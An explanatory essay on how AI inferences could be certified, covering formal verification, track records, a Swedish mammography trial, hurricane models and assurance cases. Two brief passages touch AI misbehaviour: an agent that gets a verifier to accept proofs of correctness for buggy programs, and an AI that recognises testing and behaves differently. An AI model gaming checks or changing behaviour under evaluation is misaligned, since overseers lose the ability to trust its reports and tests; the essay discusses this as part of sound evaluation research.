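The clinic could truthfully advertise that its program's lists contain the correct diagnosis for 90 per cent of patients, as long as its patients stay exchangeable. People disagree about whether a statistical guarantee like this is enough to certify an AI system. Some would certify only conclusions that come with a proof. Others would accept a good enough record of success, even when nobody can follow the system's reasoning. A third group would certify no ampliative inferences and would treat them as hypotheses for people or experiments to test.

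### Certifying only what someone can prove

Kong, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Position*, use Sudoku puzzles to argue for proof. The neural network SATNet solved 98.3 per cent of puzzles like those it had learned from, but only 3.2 per cent of a harder set with fewer digits filled in. A newer network, AKOrN, solved 89.5 per cent of the harder set. A simple program can check a finished grid in less than a microsecond. Kong and colleagues therefore want a system to release a network's answer only if it passes that check, and to give the puzzle to a conventional solver if it fails. Every answer that reaches the user is then correct, however unreliable the network is.

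Their main argument is that accuracy describes a large set of answers, whereas a user has only one. If a network is right 99.9 per cent of the time, the user can't tell from that figure whether this particular answer is wrong, but can find out by checking the grid.

Kong and colleagues demand certification only where people can state exact constraints, checking an answer takes little computation compared with finding one, and mistakes have serious consequences. The influenza diagnosis doesn't qualify, because there is no rule that a program could check it against. They answer the objection that real constraints are rarely as tidy as Sudoku's by saying that certifying part of an answer is better than certifying none. For example, a program that designs drugs can enforce the rules for how atoms bond while a neural network estimates whether the drug is toxic, though toxicity is what a patient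 would most want certified.

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) want guarantees about what AI systems do in the world. Their approach combines a safety specification, a mathematical model of the world and a verifier. For a self-driving car, the specification might forbid collisions and the world model would describe how traffic moves. The verifier would prove that the car avoids collisions in that model, or put an upper limit on their probability. They compare AI with bridges, because about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but a better theory of structures brought the failure rate below 0.4 per cent per decade.

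In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects that this only moves the problem, because someone must still show that the world model matches the real world closely enough. Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* urges extreme scepticism about strong guarantees of this kind in the near term.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every way of making AI safe relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. The guarantee can also allow for mistakes in the model. Suppose the probability that the model is wrong at each step is at most ε, however the earlier steps went. If the car provably meets its specification in the model for n steps, it will meet it in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.001 and n = 1,000, this lower bound is only 37 per cent. Raising it to 99 per cent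 over the same 1,000 steps would require an ε of about 0.00001.

They are right that tests depend on assumptions too. But people have to estimate ε by comparing the model with the world, which is an ampliative inference and not part of the proof. Anyone who certified only what they could prove would therefore certify only that the car is safe if the model is right, and somebody else would have to decide whether to allow the car on the road. Accurate predictions by the model wouldn't settle that either. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026) points out that errors can also enter through a system's observations, memory, planning or actions.

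*AI and World Models* (2026) makes the proof requirement stricter, holding that a certifiable system needs a tractable theory of the whole system, including its world model, and that a neural network therefore can't serve as the model. The model would also have to cover the social and mental worlds. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both understandable and highly accurate. They suggest that the model allow many possible behaviours for each person, and that the verifier check the specification against all of them. This makes the guarantee more trustworthy but harder to get. For example, a car that had to be safe whatever pedestrians did might have to stay parked.

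Researchers already use proofs and measured reliability together. *Neuro-Formal Verification* (Lahiri, 2026) describes a system in which an AI agent translates a Python program and its specification into a formal language, and a verifier checks the resulting proof. Lahiri tested it on 103 correct programs and 103 with bugs. When the agent worked in separate stages that hid the goal from it during translation, the system reached a verdict on 128 of the 206 programs, and 92 per cent of those verdicts were right. When the agent handled the whole task freely, the verifier accepted its proofs of correctness for 98 per cent of the correct programs and 98 per cent of the buggy ones. Since both set-ups produced proofs that passed the verifier, only a comparison with the known answers could show which one to trust.

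### Certifying by track record

People trust their eyes without knowing how vision works. In 1979 the philosopher Alvin Goldman developed this thought into reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if the process behind it usually produces true beliefs, even if the believer doesn't know why the process works. Juan Durán and Nico Formanek applied the idea to computer simulations in 2018, calling it computational reliabilism. Because nobody can follow every step of a large simulation, Durán and Formanek proposed looking for outside signs that it is reliable: tests of the program, agreement between different models, a history of successes and failures, and expert judgement. Durán and the ethicist Karin Jongsma later extended this to medical AI, but cautioned that a trustworthy result doesn't by itself settle what a doctor should do.

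Petrolo and colleagues use a testable definition of trustworthiness. A program is trustworthy for a given output if the output's frequency in trials is within a stated margin of what the user expects. Trustworthiness therefore depends on the user and the kind of output, so a program may deserve trust about past events but not about current ones.

Track records can distinguish reliable from unreliable inferences even when none of them is deductively valid. Suppose the clinic's records show that diagnoses of influenza from these symptoms are right nine times in ten, while diagnoses from a patient's day of birth are right only as often as patients have influenza. A standard requiring 85 per cent accuracy would accept diagnosis from symptoms and reject diagnosis from day of birth.

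Certifying an inference by its success rate is difficult because the rate belongs to a class of inferences, and every inference belongs to many classes. In 2025, an AI model from the European weather centre forecast the paths of hurricanes well. But its forecasts of their strength were worse than simple averages from past storms, according to Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026). Certifying all the model's hurricane forecasts as one class would mislead anyone who needed to know how strong the wind would be. Narrowing the class makes its members more like the new case but leaves fewer of them. A clinic that had seen only four healthy 22-year-olds with these symptoms would learn little from them.

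Conditions also change. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, describes a model that hospitals used to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. When independent researchers tested it, it scored 0.63 on a standard measure. Given one patient with sepsis and one without, it would assign the higher risk to the patient with sepsis 63 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for a coin toss.

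A system can even change the conditions it operates in. Dalrymple and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that covers a million miles without a test driver intervening. That is good evidence of a low failure rate on the same roads, though it only shows with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below about three failures per million miles. Human drivers may then get used to such cars and drive more aggressively around them. An advanced AI system might also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently, in which case more tests of the same kind wouldn't help.

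### AI-supported mammography in Sweden

Some of the best evidence for certifying medical AI by its results comes from breast screening. In the standard Swedish procedure, two radiologists read every mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women, in 2021 and 2022, to this procedure or to AI-supported reading. In the AI-supported group, a program assessed each mammogram to help determine whether one radiologist or two would read it. The program also helped radiologists find suspicious areas.

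The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a screening that didn't detect them, before the next round or within two years of the last one. The researchers decided in advance that AI-supported reading would count as no worse if they could rule out an increase of more than 20 per cent in this rate. The table includes detection rates that Sánchez reports from an earlier analysis of the same trial.

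| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer who got a correct all-clear | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Interval cancers were 12 per cent less common with AI support, but that difference could easily be due to chance. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 35 per cent fewer to 18 per cent more. Because the upper end of that interval is below 20 per cent more, AI-supported reading met the standard. It also cut the radiologists' reading work by 44 per cent.

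The third row of the table can improve through overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm. AI-supported screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but the rate of interval cancers was only about 0.2 per 1,000 lower. Many of the other extra cancers may be ones that would have been found later, and finding those early could save lives. Some may be overdiagnosed. Sánchez notes that the trial's analyses did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer, so we don't know how many of the extra cancers were of each kind.

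The results support certifying a screening process that includes radiologists, but they don't support certifying individual readings. For every 1,000 women screened in the AI group, the programme called back about 15 without cancer and 6.4 with it. Inferring that a woman has cancer because the programme called her back would therefore be wrong about seven times in ten, even though the programme as a whole met its standard.

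The certificate would also apply only to the software in the trial, version 1.7 of a program called Transpara. Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, ran versions 1.7 and 2.1 on 117,709 Norwegian screenings. The newer version gave the highest risk score to 93.5 per cent of the 737 cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1 per cent. Of 200 interval cancers, 90 had the highest score with the older version and 89 with the newer one, but 23 cancers had risen to that score and 24 had fallen below it. The newer version also gave the highest score to 963 of the radiologists' 3,071 false alarms, up from 774. The update is probably an improvement, but scores on old images can't show how many interval cancers there would be if radiologists worked with it.

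"AI-supported mammography" is too broad a class to certify. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* compares the Swedish trial with two other prospective studies. In one, AI replaced one of two radiologists, and in the other, it supported a single radiologist in Korea. The combined detection rate across the three studies was 13 per cent higher with AI, with a confidence interval from 17 per cent lower to 55 per cent higher. The reviewers advise against using this figure because the studies were designed to answer different questions.

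### Hurricane forecasts

Forecasters can score an AI weather model much sooner, because the storm itself shows within days whether a forecast was right. The US National Hurricane Center measures the distance between each forecast position and the storm's actual position. It then calculates skill as

skill = 100 × (b − f) / b,

where f is the forecast's error and b is the error of a simple baseline that uses no information about the current state of the atmosphere. In 2025, the skill of the center's official Atlantic forecasts reached 72 per cent for storm positions two days ahead, as Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Verification Report*, calculate.

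Google DeepMind's AI model did slightly better than the official Atlantic forecasts up to three days ahead that year, and it beat the official eastern Pacific forecasts from two to five days ahead. Local 10 reports that, as of 6 September 2026, the model's position errors for the current season were up to 30 per cent smaller than the center's at five days. According to Google DeepMind (2026), its three-day forecasts are on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts.

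A single success is weak evidence for a model, though it attracts more attention than an average. Meszaros (2026) recounts in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* that the model pointed to the western Florida Panhandle from the start for Hurricane Isaias in October 2026, while conventional models first pointed towards Louisiana. Wallace Hogsett, the center's science operations officer, warns against judging a model by one success or failure in the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*. Even a whole season provides less evidence than the number of forecasts suggests, because forecasts for the same storm tend to go wrong together. The center's 240 Atlantic forecasts in 2025 covered only 13 storms.

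### Treating conclusions as hypotheses

The center tested the new AI models before relying on them, and it now uses their output to guide human forecasters, who issue the official forecast. Hogsett's answer to whether AI will replace these forecasters is "a resounding 'no'", because no model is perfect and somebody has to interpret the results.

A more radical version of this caution would certify no ampliative inferences at all. For Peirce, abduction only supplied hypotheses to test. The philosopher Karl Popper went further and held that science can do without induction. On his account, scientists make guesses, which nobody has to certify, then deduce predictions from them and discard a guess when its prediction fails. The last step is deductively valid, because a hypothesis that entails a false prediction must be false.

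Popper's reliance on testing suits a system such as Kosmos, the AI scientist. If Kosmos proposes that the gene CDO1 predicts how breast cancer cells respond to radiation, a laboratory can test fresh cell lines, and a wrong guess wastes only time and money. Testing works less well for a mayor who must decide on Wednesday whether to evacuate a city, because nobody can test the prediction that a storm will hit on Friday before then. The American philosopher Wesley Salmon raised this kind of objection to Popper. He argued that a hypothesis that has survived its tests has only a record of past success, and that anyone who acts on it expects that success to continue.

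Putting people between the AI system and the decision also has measurable drawbacks. If the official hurricane forecasts had copied DeepMind's in 2026, their position errors at five days would have been up to 30 per cent smaller. If two radiologists had checked every mammogram in the Swedish trial's AI group, most of the reduction in workload would have disappeared. In another randomised trial that Sánchez describes, doctors scored 76 per cent on written diagnostic cases with GPT-4's help and 74 per cent without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent. The doctors had a good source of hypotheses but gained little from it. Written cases leave out much of a doctor's work, though, so the trial doesn't show that patients would do better with the model alone.

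But people who use a forecast care about more than its average error. DeepMind's predicted path for Hurricane Lowell in September 2026 jumped around between runs, while the official forecast moved steadily east. James Franklin, a former branch chief at the center, thought the official forecast had settled on the right path sooner, although DeepMind's errors were smaller overall. The center knowingly gives up some accuracy for steadiness because officials plan evacuations around its forecasts.

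People can test an AI system's hypotheses only if they keep the skill to do so. Sánchez reports a study of doctors who look for adenomas, growths that can turn into bowel cancer. The doctors found adenomas in 28.4 per cent of examinations before they routinely used AI, and in 22.4 per cent afterwards, when they worked without it. It was a before-and-after study, so other changes could explain the drop.

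### How the cost of error sets the threshold

Anyone who certifies an inference by evidence has to decide how much is enough. In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists can't do this without making a value judgement. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so accepting one means deciding that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it should be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We would want much better evidence that a drug contains no poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers use the term "inductive risk" for the risk of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one.

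A short calculation makes the point exact. Suppose that a conclusion has probability p, that accepting it if it is false costs F, that rejecting it if it is true costs R, and that correct decisions cost nothing. The expected cost of accepting it is (1 − p)F, and the expected cost of rejecting it is pR. Accepting is cheaper when (1 − p)F < pR, which means

p > F / (F + R).

If the two mistakes are equally bad (1:1), the threshold is 1/2. If accepting a falsehood is 99 times as bad as rejecting a truth (99:1), the threshold is 99/100. The table applies both thresholds to the clinic's patients, using the probabilities from Bayes' theorem.

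| Patient | Probability of influenza | Accept at 1:1? | Accept at 99:1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer, symptoms only | 20% | no | no |
| Winter, symptoms only | 77% | yes | no |
| Summer, with a positive test | 93% | yes | no |
| Winter, with a positive test | 99.4% | yes | yes |

The ratio can also justify acting on a low probability. If failing to evacuate a city is 99 times as bad as evacuating it unnecessarily, the mayor should act on anything above a 1 per cent chance that the storm will hit. The formula leaves out other options, such as ordering another test or waiting for the next forecast, which are often better than deciding at once.

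### Thresholds without values

The philosopher Heather Douglas argued in 2000 that values also enter long before the final decision. One of her cases was research on whether dioxin causes cancer, in which pathologists disagreed about which slides of rat livers showed tumours. Counting the doubtful slides as tumours raises the risk of a false alarm, and leaving them out raises the risk of missing a real danger. The clinic faces the same choice when it has to classify patients with unclear test results to calculate its program's success rate.

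Other philosophers have defended thresholds, or at least reports, that don't depend on such values. Richard Jeffrey answered Rudner in 1956 that scientists should report the probabilities of hypotheses instead of accepting or rejecting them. Other people should then make the decisions, because one result can inform many decisions in which errors have different consequences. Rudner had already argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 77 per cent has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 77 per cent, and must have decided that the evidence for it was good enough. Jeffrey's defenders can answer that having a degree of confidence is different from accepting a statement about it.

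Isaac Levi, by contrast, thought that scientists do accept hypotheses but can follow their field's standards of evidence and ignore the practical consequences. With fixed standards, users know what a certificate means, whoever issued it. Fixed standards also make it harder for a certifier to relax the requirements for a favoured product, or to impose private values on people who never agreed to them.

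For most certificates, Jeffrey's advice seems the best place to start. If a certificate gives a hurricane model's error rates, a mayor and a shipping company can apply different thresholds to the same forecast. But Douglas's point still applies to how the errors were counted, and a summary score can contain a value judgement that users don't notice. One of the hurricane center's scores, for storms that strengthen rapidly, penalises misses and false alarms equally. A mayor who thinks misses are 99 times worse shouldn't choose a model by that score.

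Anyone who has to approve or refuse a system has to choose the threshold themselves. The Swedish researchers set their limit at a 20 per cent increase in interval cancers. With two radiologists, 1.76 women per 1,000 had an interval cancer, so an increase of that size would mean about one more for every 2,800 women. Statistics can't settle whether less work and earlier detection justify that increase. Proof doesn't remove the need for such a choice either. Dalrymple and colleagues want the safety specification to state how much risk society will accept, ideally after collective deliberation.

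### Assurance cases

Engineers can combine proofs, test results and expert judgement in an assurance case, a structured argument that a system has some property, such as safety, for a particular use in a particular setting. When the property is safety, they call it a safety case. Operators of British offshore oil platforms have had to write safety cases since the inquiry into the 1988 Piper Alpha disaster, which killed 167 people. Dalrymple and colleagues want safety cases for AI with quantified guarantees, which could rest on tests, theory or both.

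Suppose a hospital outside Sweden wants to adopt AI-supported mammography. Its case might run:

- A: In the Swedish programme, AI-supported reading increases interval cancers by at most 20 per cent, if at all.
- B: Our hospital uses the same software version and the same rules for reading.
- C: If A and B are true, the same limit holds for our hospital.
- So the same limit holds for our hospital.

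The argument is valid, but each premise rests on evidence that doesn't guarantee it. The trial supports A, an inspection of the hospital's computers and procedures supports B, and a comparison of its patients, X-ray machines and radiologists with Sweden's supports C. If the hospital puts the uncertainty of A at 3 per cent, of B at 1 per cent and of C at 15 per cent, the conclusion is at least 81 per cent probable by Adams's result. I made up these numbers for illustration, but a hospital that wrote down its own would see which premise was most uncertain and could run a local trial to reduce that uncertainty.

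Engineers disagree about whether the inner steps of an assurance case must be deductive. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who call their approach Assurance 2.0, think they should be, so that the only doubt is about how well the evidence supports the premises. They argue that if a step's premises don't guarantee its conclusion, an assumption is missing, and reviewers can't assess it until someone writes it down. Their approach draws on Leo Groarke's deductivism.

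Their opponents can appeal to the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who argued in 1958 that formal logic is a poor model for most practical arguments. On his account, A and B could support the conclusion directly, qualified by "probably" and a list of exceptions. This is closer to how engineers talk, and it avoids premises like C, which sound more definite than the evidence warrants and can make a weak argument look rigorous.

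The deductive form is the better choice for a certificate, for the reason Bloomfield and Rushby give, as long as people are honest about their doubts over premises like C.

Neither form stops people from arguing for a conclusion they have already reached. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. In 2009 an official review by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the aircraft's safety case had been undermined by a general assumption that it was safe anyway. Bloomfield and Rushby ask people writing a case to search for "defeaters", or reasons to doubt it, and to record how they dealt with each.

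### What a certificate would have to state

New information can undo an ampliative inference, so its certificate has to state which cases it covers, how strong the evidence is and what would bring it to an end. The Swedish trial could support this one:

| What to state | Entry for AI-supported mammography |
|---|---|
| Procedure | Transpara 1.7 assesses each examination and helps radiologists find suspicious areas; one or two radiologists read it, depending on the assessment |
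| Claim | Compared with two radiologists, the procedure increases interval cancers by at most 20%, if at all |
| Cases covered | Women in the Swedish screening programme |
| Evidence | A randomised trial of 105,934 women, 19 of whom the analysis excluded; interval cancers 12% less common, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% fewer to 18% more |
| Threshold, and who chose it | An increase of 20%; the trial's researchers, in advance |
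| Error rates for single results | About 70% of the women called back don't have cancer; 1.55 per 1,000 women screened have an interval cancer |
| Not measured | Deaths from breast cancer; overdiagnosis |
| Assumption | Future patients, equipment and radiologists resemble those in the trial |
| Grounds for withdrawal | New software, a change in who attends or who reads the images, or a rise in interval cancers |

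A hospital elsewhere could use the certificate as evidence for premise A of its assurance case, but would have to support B and C itself. A woman in the Swedish programme could learn from the certificate how well the programme works, but not the probability that she has cancer, which also depends on things like her age and family history.

The rule about new software would have mattered immediately. Researchers have to wait about two years after a screening to count the interval cancers, and Gommers and colleagues published their results in January 2026. Clinics had been able to buy version 2.1 since December 2024, so a hospital that read the results and ordered the latest version would have bought a program the certificate didn't cover.
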